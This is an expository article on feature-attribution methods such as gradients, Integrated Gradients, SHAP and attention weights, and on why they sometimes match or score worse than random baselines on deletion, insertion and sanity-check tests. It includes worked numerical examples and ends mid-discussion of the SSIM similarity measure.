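# Attribution methods that score worse than random on faithfulness tests

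## Attribution scores, faithfulness tests and random baselines

An attribution method scores the parts of a model's input, or of the model itself, by how much each one mattered to a particular output. In an image classifier, the input parts are usually pixels; in a language model, they are tokens (words and word fragments); and in a credit model, they are the fields of an application form. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes any explanation of input features as a list of numbers, one per feature, that can be sorted into a ranking. The list is called a saliency map when it is shown as a heat map over an image.

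Developers use attributions to find out why a model made a mistake, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. A lender in the United States that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that researchers have proposed using attribution methods to write these statements. All these uses assume that the scores are faithful, meaning that they match what the model depends on.

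Researchers test whether attribution scores are faithful by removing the high-scoring features and recording how the output changes. If the scores are faithful, the output should change more than it does when the same number of features is removed at random, but often it does not. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) cites earlier work on graph data in which existing methods struggled to beat randomly chosen edges. On some tests, attributions score worse than random. The meaning of such a result depends on what the method computed and what the test measured.

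### How the main methods compute a score

The simplest method uses the gradient, which consists of the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature. Each derivative measures how fast the output changes when only that feature changes by a tiny amount. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute all the derivatives. Many users then multiply each derivative by the feature's value, by analogy with linear models, where a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value.

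Gradients can understate a feature's contribution when the output flattens out, which is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the entire output. The same problem occurs when the curve is only nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the output is 0.993 above its value at zero, but the gradient is only 0.034.

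Integrated Gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along a straight line instead of reading it at one point. The line starts at a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and ends at the actual input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

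Shapley-value methods come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known version for machine learning. Take a feature i and any subset S of the other features, and compare the model's output with S and i present to its output with S alone. The Shapley value is a weighted average of that difference over every possible S:

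φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

with n the number of features. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets, so practical versions sample them. Kernel SHAP, for instance, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on partly masked inputs. An older method called LIME does much the same with different weights. Somebody also has to decide what f(S) means when a model cannot accept missing inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe two common conventions: fill the gaps from reference data regardless of the features still present, or fill them with values likely given those features. The two agree only when the features are independent.

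Even methods with good mathematical justifications can disagree. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

Attention weights can serve as attribution scores without extra computation. Many language models contain an attention step that takes a weighted average of their internal representations of the tokens, and a user can read off the weights. However, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, that the model has already mixed information between tokens by this stage. A large weight at one word's position may therefore reflect content from its neighbours.

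Graph neural networks take in data such as molecules or social networks and pass messages along the edges that join the nodes. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) weakens each edge by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. It tunes these numbers, which form a mask, by gradient descent so that the weakened graph still produces the original prediction, with penalties for keeping too much. It then discards the edges with low values, and the remaining subgraph is the explanation. He and Mishne show how closely this mask can follow the plain gradient. Without the penalties, the best mask value for an edge is 1 if strengthening the edge always raises the score of the predicted class, and 0 if strengthening it always lowers the score. In those cases the mask records little more than the sign of the edge's gradient.

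### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, could mistake that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

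An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output.

Comparison with human annotations fails for a related reason. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "car" because of the road in it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, observe that scoring the saliency map against a box drawn around the car would penalise a map that correctly picked out the road. A faithfulness test therefore has to check the explanation against the model rather than human opinion. Even then the measurement is indirect, because nobody can observe the reasoning process itself. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language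 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg would also judge faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

### What the tests measure

The basic quantity is the removal effect, which is the model's output on the full input minus its output with one feature removed. Since most models need a value in every slot, removing a feature usually means replacing it. The removal operator is the rule for how to remove a feature. It might replace a pixel with grey, blur part of an image, delete a word or substitute a sampled one. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of attribution methods are highly sensitive to the choice of operator.

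Petsiuk and colleagues built two widely used tests on the idea of removal. In the deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels in order from highest score to lowest and plots the model's probability for the original class against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, so a small area under it is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, report a deletion area of 0.27 for Integrated Gradients on a photo of an albatross. They interpret this to mean that roughly 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the bird.

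For text, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring tokens as the explanation r and compute two differences, where m(·) is the probability of the originally predicted class:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, because removing the tokens a prediction relies on should weaken it, and keeping only those tokens should nearly reproduce it. Both scores are averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens so that they don't depend on one cut-off.

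Another test uses the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines faithfulness as the correlation, across many random feature subsets of the same size, between a subset's summed attributions and the change in output when its features are set to a baseline value. A negative correlation means that subsets with higher summed attributions tend to produce smaller changes in output.

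These numbers mean little without a comparison. Any model loses confidence once enough of the image is gone, so a deletion area of 0.27 could be excellent or mediocre. The random baseline is the score that an equal number of randomly chosen features gets on the same test. DeYoung and colleagues average theirs over ten random runs. Researchers can also report a win rate, the share of random feature sets of equal size that the explanation beats.

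Hama and colleagues prove that if a model adds up separate contributions from its features, a random order produces, on average, a straight line from the first output to the last, so the baseline can be calculated without testing random orders. This rule fails when features interact. For example, removing either feature from min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) sends the output from 1 to 0, so every order has an area of 0.25, compared with 0.50 under the straight line. A method judged against the line would look better than random here, even though every order gets the same score.

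Attributions sometimes beat random ordering on faithfulness tests. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares attribution-ordered and random-ordered deletion and insertion curves on 30 sales series and tests whether the average gap differs from zero. It finds that the attributions do clearly better than random on both deletion and insertion.

### A worked example

Consider a model with two inputs,

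f = min(1, 10·x₁) + 0.2·x₂

at the point (1, 1), where its output is 1.2. Removal means setting a feature to 0. Without x₁ the output is 0.2, and without x₂ it is 1.0, so the removal effects are 1.0 and 0.2. The first feature matters five times as much.

The gradient gives the opposite ranking, with x₂ first. The first term stops growing at x₁ = 0.1, so its derivative at x₁ = 1 is 0, while the derivative with respect to x₂ is 0.2.

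Deleting in that order takes the output from 1.2 to 1.0 and then to 0. With the fraction removed on the horizontal axis, each step is half a unit wide, and the area is the sum of two trapezoids: 0.5 × (1.2 + 1.0)/2 + 0.5 × (1.0 + 0)/2 = 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80. In the correct order the output goes 1.2, 0.2, 0, and the area is 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40. A random order is equally likely to be either, which gives 0.60 on average. That is also the area under the straight line from 1.2 to 0, as it should be for a model whose terms simply add. The other tests agree, taking the single top feature as the explanation and using f itself in place of a probability:

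| Test | Gradient order | Correct order | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Integrated Gradients gives the correct scores in this example. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the derivative for x₁ is 10 over the first tenth and 0 afterwards, which averages to 1.0. The derivative for x₂ averages 0.2. Both scores match the Shapley values. However, an implementation that evaluated the gradient only at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would miss the steep stretch and give x₁ a score of zero.

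### Matching random, losing to random and running backwards

Papers and their readers often run together three different findings under the heading of failure.

A test may detect no difference between an attribution and a random ranking, either because the scores carry no information about removal effects or because the test is too weak. ERASER reports a case where the two explanations can be compared. On articles about clinical trials, averaging nearly 5,000 tokens, attention weights agreed with the evidence marked by medical doctors far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, on a scale where 1 is perfect). But the weights were no more faithful than chance, scoring −0.002 on comprehensiveness against −0.001 for random scores, and −0.023 on sufficiency against −0.026. The gradient, tested on the same model, scored better on both, at 0.046 and −0.138. Since the tests could detect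 a better ranking, the attention weights are a more likely explanation for the result than a weak test.

Another finding is that the attribution is reliably worse than random, which takes more than one input to establish. Random rankings vary, and on a single input about half of them will typically score below their own average. In the worked example, the gradient had an even chance of looking bad by luck, because two features have only two orders. Repeating the test over many inputs rules out luck. If x₁ and x₂ vary evenly between 0 and 1, x₁ exceeds 0.1 in nine cases out of ten, and the gradient puts the features in the wrong order in all nine, while a random ranking errs in five out of ten. A deficit that persists across many inputs and many random draws points to a mechanism, here saturation, that steers the method towards features with small removal effects, so the scores do contain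 information, though not the kind their user expects.

The remaining finding is a negative correlation between scores and removal effects. With two features, this is equivalent to scoring worse than random, but with more features a method can do one without the other. Suppose ten features have separate removal effects of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and a method ranks the weakest first and the other nine in the correct order. The rank correlation is +0.45, yet removing the method's top feature has an effect of only 1, compared with an average of 5.5 for a random feature. If the method instead ranks the strongest feature first and the other nine in reverse order, the correlation is −0.45, but its top pick is the best possible. A reliably negative correlation over the whole list implies that reversing the ranking would improve it, whereas reversing a ranking that only matches random would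 not.

A negative correlation needs the same caution as a score below the baseline. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of intervening on them. For a linear classifier, the correlation that took direction into account was −0.054, with a corrected p-value of 0.563, so there was no detectable relationship. The same scores did correlate with the importance of the effects, with a coefficient of +0.256 and a corrected p-value of 0.011. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) similarly distinguishes scores with the right sign from scores with the right magnitude, and a method can get one right and the other wrong.

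### Where a poor score comes from

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between side effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

In the worked example, replacing the gradient with Integrated Gradients fixes the problem. Potyka and colleagues would still blame the use of the gradient to predict the effect of a deletion, rather than the gradient itself. They prove that, for smooth models on continuous data, any method whose scores give the right direction for small changes must agree in sign with the gradient. The gradient at (1, 1) is correct for small changes, since moving x₁ from 1 to 0.9 doesn't change the output. It fails only to describe what happens when x₁ goes all the way to 0, which is what the deletion test measures.

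Changing the test also changes the result. If removing a feature meant setting it to 0.5, removing x₁ would have no effect and removing x₂ would lower the output by 0.1, so the gradient order would be correct. In real tests, a half-erased image is also out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop because the input is unfamiliar and not because the missing pixels mattered. Some researchers avoid this problem by retraining the model on the altered data, which takes considerable computation.

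Shanklin and colleagues prove that two tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. ERASER reports an example on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The gradient scored better than random on comprehensiveness (0.024 against 0.000) but worse on sufficiency (0.031 against 0.005, where lower is better). Computing an attribution exactly doesn't guarantee the best score either. Hama and colleagues construct a three-feature model in which sorting by exact Shapley values gives a worse insertion curve than another order, because the Shapley value averages an interaction over all orders and the curve records it in only one.

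The model also affects how much an attribution's score can differ from the random baseline. DeYoung and colleagues noticed that when a model did its task badly, the scores of good and bad token orderings tended to differ only marginally. Even an accurate model may give no basis for ranking words. If it gave equal weight to each of a hundred words, the faithful attribution would be a hundred equal scores, and every ranking would match the random baseline.

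## What can be proved about attributions and random guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a family of methods including Integrated Gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing at answering some basic questions about a model. The theorem concerns how a model behaves near an input, and most deletion tests measure something else, so it does not by itself explain why attributions fail faithfulness tests.

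### The theorem

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness again means that the scores add up to a difference in output, but the baseline may now be a whole distribution of inputs X instead of a single x′:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

When the model is a sum of single-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

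Bilodeau and colleagues state the user's task as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. The null hypothesis is that the output stays constant when the watermark feature changes by at most δ, and the alternative is that the output varies noticeably. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the null. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. In a second task, which they call recourse, the user decides whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, for instance whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk of default.

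A biased coin that rejects with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p for every model, so the two always sum to 1. The theorem says that no test based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee more than the coin does:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both quantities are worst cases over a class of models. The class must include piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. The class of ordinary neural networks with ReLU units meets this condition.

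### Different models with the same score

The proof constructs models with any chosen behaviour near x and any chosen attribution. One feature is enough to see how this works. Completeness forces the feature's score to equal f(x) − f(x′), whatever the curve does in between. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
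| A: min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | flat |
| B: x | 0 | 1 | 1 | rising, slope 1 |
| C: min(4x, 3 − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | falling, slope −2 |

A user who wants to know whether the model is flat near 1 sees the same score for A and B, and so rejects the null with the same probability p for both. That gives a specificity of 1 − p on A and a sensitivity of p on B. The specificity and sensitivity guaranteed for the whole class cannot exceed those values, so their sum is at most 1. The same argument applies to the recourse test, using B and C. It also extends to models with many features because, by linearity, adding any function of the other features to A, B and C leaves this feature's score at 1.

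The attributions for the models used to prove the impossibility would still pass a deletion test perfectly, provided the test used the same baseline. Replacing x with 0 lowers the output by exactly 1 in all three models, which equals the attribution score. The same is true of any model that adds up separate contributions from its features, because a complete and linear method with a single baseline gives each feature a score equal to its removal effect. If the test instead replaced x with a nearby value, such as 0.75, the removal effects would be 0 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.5 for C.

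The theorem also does not imply that attributions score below random. If attributions led to the wrong conclusion for every model in the class, a user could reverse each conclusion and do better than random guessing, which the theorem also rules out. The inequality limits what a user can be sure of without knowing more about the model. Attributions could still do much better or much worse than chance on the networks that people actually train.

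### Trained networks and direct queries

To test whether trained networks behave like the constructed ones, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy on real data. They compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features with the network's measured behaviour. Their examples include the recourse task on a wine-quality dataset and the watermark-style task on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The pairs of sensitivity and specificity lay close to the line for random guessing. Accuracy was sometimes above 50%, but the attributions did not beat guessing, which also exceeds 50% when one answer is more common.

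This half of the paper is more worrying for anyone who uses attributions, because nobody designed these networks to be misleading. However, it is evidence that attributions match random guessing on questions about local behaviour, not that they do worse.

Their remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than L per unit of input, and the user wants to detect variation of size ε within a distance δ. They prove that some test with n evaluations of the model has a specificity of 1 and

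sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The natural way to tell whether a model is flat or varying near x is to evaluate it at nearby points and see whether the output changes. A flat model never produces a false alarm, and repeated evaluations eventually detect a varying one. If ε is a tenth of Lδ, ten evaluations give a sensitivity of 89% and twenty give 99%. If ε is a thousandth of Lδ, reaching 99% takes about 2,300 evaluations for a single feature. Integrated Gradients needs at most a few hundred gradient evaluations for all the features together, so the guarantee can take much more computation.

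### Effects that cancel

The impossibility theorem has little bearing on deletion tests, but these tests directly reveal other failures of the same methods. Consider f = (x₁ − x₂)² at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The partial derivatives are 2(x₁ − x₂) and −2(x₁ − x₂). Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x₁ and x₂ are equal, so both derivatives are zero along the whole path and both features score zero. Yet replacing either feature alone with 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

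Evaluating the gradient at more points would not help, because the exact integral is zero. Shapley values have the same problem. Adding x₁ to an empty set raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it after x₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the average change is zero. Any complete method that treats the two features alike must give each a score of zero, because the output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, and the two equal scores must therefore sum to 0.

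A small change to the model makes Integrated Gradients score worse than random. Let f = 1 − (x₁ − x₂)² + 0.1·x₃ at (1, 1, 1). This could describe a fraud check that looks mainly at whether two fields on a form match. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0 and x₃ a score of 0.1, so it ranks x₃ first. Removing x₃ lowers the output by 0.1, while removing x₁ or x₂ lowers it by 1, and removing a randomly chosen feature lowers it by 0.7 on average. Lower is better for the area under the full deletion curve, which is 0.68 for Integrated Gradients and 0.61 for a random order.

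This result depends on the sign of the change in output. If the model instead detected mismatches, with f = (x₁ − x₂)² + 0.1·x₃, removing x₁ would raise the output by 1. Under a test that gives credit only for decreases in output, x₃ would then be the correct first feature to remove, and the attribution would beat random guessing.

Cancellation can also happen within a single feature. Potyka and colleagues give the example of an anomaly detector whose output is the logistic function of x², so values far from zero in either direction look suspicious. Increasing x from −0.5 to 0 lowers the output from about 0.56 to 0.5, and increasing it further to 1 raises the output to about 0.73. No single positive or negative score can describe both changes. The paper adds that averaging gradients over such a region can suggest a steady trend where none exists.

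### Flat stretches on the integration path

Integrated Gradients handles saturation in the earlier two-feature example, but a long flat stretch on the path can still distort the scores. At each point on the path, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ over all the features. Where the output is flat, this sum is zero, but positive and negative terms can cancel. Features then keep accumulating score while the output stays constant, and they accumulate more over a longer stretch.

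For an extreme case, take g = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂ − 1)² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 0 along the whole diagonal. It is also 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so removing either feature, or both, has no effect. On the path the partial derivatives are (2α − 1)² and −(2α − 1)², and integrating them gives

IG₁ = ∫₀¹ (2α − 1)² dα = 1/3,  IG₂ = −1/3

If the model also contains a term 0.2·x₃, Integrated Gradients ranks x₁ first, although x₃ is the only feature whose removal changes the output. Removing x₁ changes the output by 0, while removing a random feature changes it by about 0.07 on average. The Shapley values are correct at 0, 0 and 0.2. They depend only on the model's outputs with features present or absent, not on the path in between.

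The steep part of the path causes a different bias. If the output climbs to its final value in the first few percent of the path, nearly all the net score comes from inputs close to the baseline. With a black baseline, those inputs are almost-black versions of the photograph. Suppose a classifier recognises a dim bird by its outline and a fully lit one by its colour. Integrated Gradients could credit the outline, because the output had already levelled off by the time colour started to matter. In a deletion test on the fully lit photograph, however, removing the colour pixels would have the larger effect.

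More gradient evaluations help when a coarse approximation skips a steep stretch, but they would not fix these two biases, because the exact integral has them too.

### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Shapley values do not use a path, but they average over many sets of features, which can produce misrankings of its own. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compared exact Shapley values with a logic-based definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees a prediction if fixing those features at their current values keeps the output the same whatever values the others take. The set is minimal if dropping any member breaks the guarantee, and a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set. Changing an irrelevant feature on its own never changes the prediction, so its removal effect is zero.

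Their example has four yes-or-no features. The output is 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0 and x₁ is irrelevant, because fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0 keeps the output at 0 whatever x₁ is. Flipping any one of the other three features changes the output to 1. Yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.1719, while the others have −0.1198 each.

The large score for x₁ comes from its effect when the other features are unknown. The average output across all sixteen inputs is 3/16, and learning that x₁ = 0 doubles it to 3/8. Once the other three values are known to be 0, learning x₁ does not change the expected output, but the Shapley formula averages over both cases. A user who ranks features by absolute score and flips the top one sees no change, whereas flipping a random feature changes the output with probability 3/4.

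Ranking features by support for the prediction would put x₁ last, since its sign is opposite to the others'. Marques-Silva and Huang answer this objection by arguing that x₁ plays no part in producing or changing the output. They also find that in 11.65% of all non-constant functions of four yes-or-no variables, an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one with the same sign.

They checked every one of those 65,534 functions at all sixteen inputs. The share of functions with at least one bad input is much larger than the share of inputs that go wrong, and their counts also allow a comparison with random rankings:

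| Misranking by absolute score | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs | Random ranking, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% | at least 56% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% | at least 19% |

The last column follows from counting. Every input has a relevant feature, and at least 781,696 of the 1,048,544 inputs also have an irrelevant one. For those inputs, a random order of the four features ranks all the relevant ones above the irrelevant ones at most a quarter of the time, and ranks an irrelevant one first at least a quarter of the time. Exact Shapley values therefore misrank features far less often than a random order does, at least when every function counts equally. Trained models are a small and unusual selection of functions, so their rates could be quite different.

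Later work found more counterexamples. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking can occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adds cases from decision trees and decision diagrams. The problem does not appear everywhere. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that, on the parity5+5 dataset, the only irrelevant feature scored lower than several relevant ones.

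All these results concern exact scores. *The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that the SHAP software only approximates them. This gives its users little reassurance, because Marques-Silva and Huang found little or no correlation between the exact values and the software's output in their experiments.

The replies mostly propose replacement scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) lists several, including some based on indices of voting power. An earlier version, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), attributes the problem to how SHAP defines its scores and defends the underlying Shapley value. The four-feature example supports this view. If the payoff for a set of features were 1 when the set guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the ordinary Shapley formula would give x₂, x₃ and x₄ a third each and x₁ nothing. By July 2026, Marques-Silva was presenting a corrected score,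 nuSHAP, in the talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026). Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, go further and advocate symbolic methods, which derive explanations by logical reasoning about the model.

Much of this dispute is about what a score should measure. SHAP measures how far each feature's value moves the expected output, starting with the other features unknown, and x₁ = 0 does move it. Someone who wants to know what would change this particular decision needs the logical definition or a removal test.

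### Narrower classes of model

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem depends on a rich class of models, so one way around it is to assume that the model is simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out how simple it has to be. They start with all the functions in a class that agree with the model's output at x, then keep only those that would receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions are less able than the full set to fit random labels, a standard measure of flexibility.

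By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny wiggle at x can give the function any gradient there without affecting its output elsewhere. Limiting the function's steepness does not rule this out. The gradient becomes informative once there is also a limit on how fast it can change. SHAP is informative for decision trees of bounded depth but uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even in models that add up one tree per feature.

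Günther and colleagues also describe a weakness of SHAP involving out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose two features are always equal in the real data. The common version of SHAP mixes feature values from different examples, so it evaluates the model at points where the two features differ. In their construction, changing the model only at those points changes the SHAP scores but leaves every prediction on real data unchanged.

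A faithful explanation need not be informative. Günther and colleagues point out that an "explanation" that repeated the model's output would be perfectly faithful but would tell the user nothing new. Their positive results also cover the models that least need explaining. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, had already made that complaint about guarantees for attribution methods in general.

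Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show what happens as a model approaches a straight line. They consider methods that are complete and linear, give zero to features the model never uses, and respond smoothly to changes in the model. Linearity here has a stronger meaning than in the impossibility theorem: the scores for the sum of any two models must be the sum of their scores. For a smooth model, every such method equals the gradient times (x − x′), plus a remainder of size at most

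Lₓ · d · M / 2

where d is the number of features, M is the model's maximum curvature and Lₓ measures how strongly the method responds to changes in the model. A linear model has no curvature, so the methods all agree and their scores equal the removal effects. The bound grows with the number of features, however, and an image can have more than a hundred thousand of them. Unless the curvature is minute, the methods have plenty of room to disagree with one another and with a deletion test.

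In *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads give a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up to the output. (They wrongly describe the 2024 theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.) The short proof is that equally good models can rely on correlated features in opposite orders, so any fixed ranking is wrong about one of them.

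In Caraker and colleagues' example of a credit model, income and debt-to-income ratio swap places as the most important feature in about half of the retrained versions. Each ranking may be faithful to its own version. They recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models, which gives stable scores with the two features tied. But a lender deploys only one of those models, and if that model relies mostly on income, the averaged scores describe its decisions less faithfully than its own scores would.

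## Tests that scramble the model or plant a known answer

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and some widely used methods failed them. Other researchers plant a signal in the training data, or build a network by hand, so that they know which pixels matter before they compute any scores. Neither approach deletes pixels from photographs, so the results don't depend on how a network reacts to half-erased images.

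### Random weights and random labels

The parameter test compares the saliency map of a trained network with the map the same network produces once random numbers have replaced its learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers one after another, from the output back to the input, and measured after each step how similar the map was to the original. They also ran a version that randomised only one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others. Their networks included Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

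In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of scrambling the weights, then trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than guessing on new images. Its explanations should therefore look different from those of a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from the correct labels.

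| Method | How it computes a map | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the output with respect to each pixel | Map changes: passes |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, which gives a coarse map | Map changes: passes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Map hardly changes when the weights do: fails |
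| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Map hardly changes when the weights do: fails |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Multiply a gradient, or an average of gradients, by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline | Depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs |

The split result in the last row comes from multiplying by the input. Suppose one pixel in five of a digit image carries ink, all equally bright, and the background is exactly zero. If we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients, the background scores are zero both times, so the two maps have a rank correlation of 0.98 when the comparison ignores signs. When it keeps the signs, the correlation is 0, because each inked pixel's score is as likely to change sign as to keep it. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. The signed correlation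 for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, while the outline of a bird stayed visible as they randomised several more blocks.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. A network with a single convolutional layer shows why edges appear. The layer slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image and discards negative results. The gradient at any pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes along the edge of a wing, so the outline appears in the map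 even if the filter is random.

A failed randomisation test shows that a map is insensitive to what the network learned. It doesn't show that the map's ranking of pixels is reversed, or even that it is worse than random. An edge detector would fail both tests, but if a network recognises birds by their outlines, deleting the edge pixels first would still hurt its performance more than deleting random pixels. For this reason, a benchmark that retrains networks on altered images includes the Sobel filter, another edge detector, as a control. Passing the tests also shows little on its own. A method that assigned each pixel a new random number would pass both, as would one that computed the correct scores and then reversed their signs.

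### Objections to the parameter test

In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues reported such a case in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They replaced regions of photographs with blurred copies, in order of attributed importance, and recorded how quickly three networks' confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than all three on the parameter test. The same three methods also clearly lost to several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer.

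Part of the explanation lies in how the parameter test measures similarity. One of its measures, the structural similarity index, compares matching patches A and B of two maps:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

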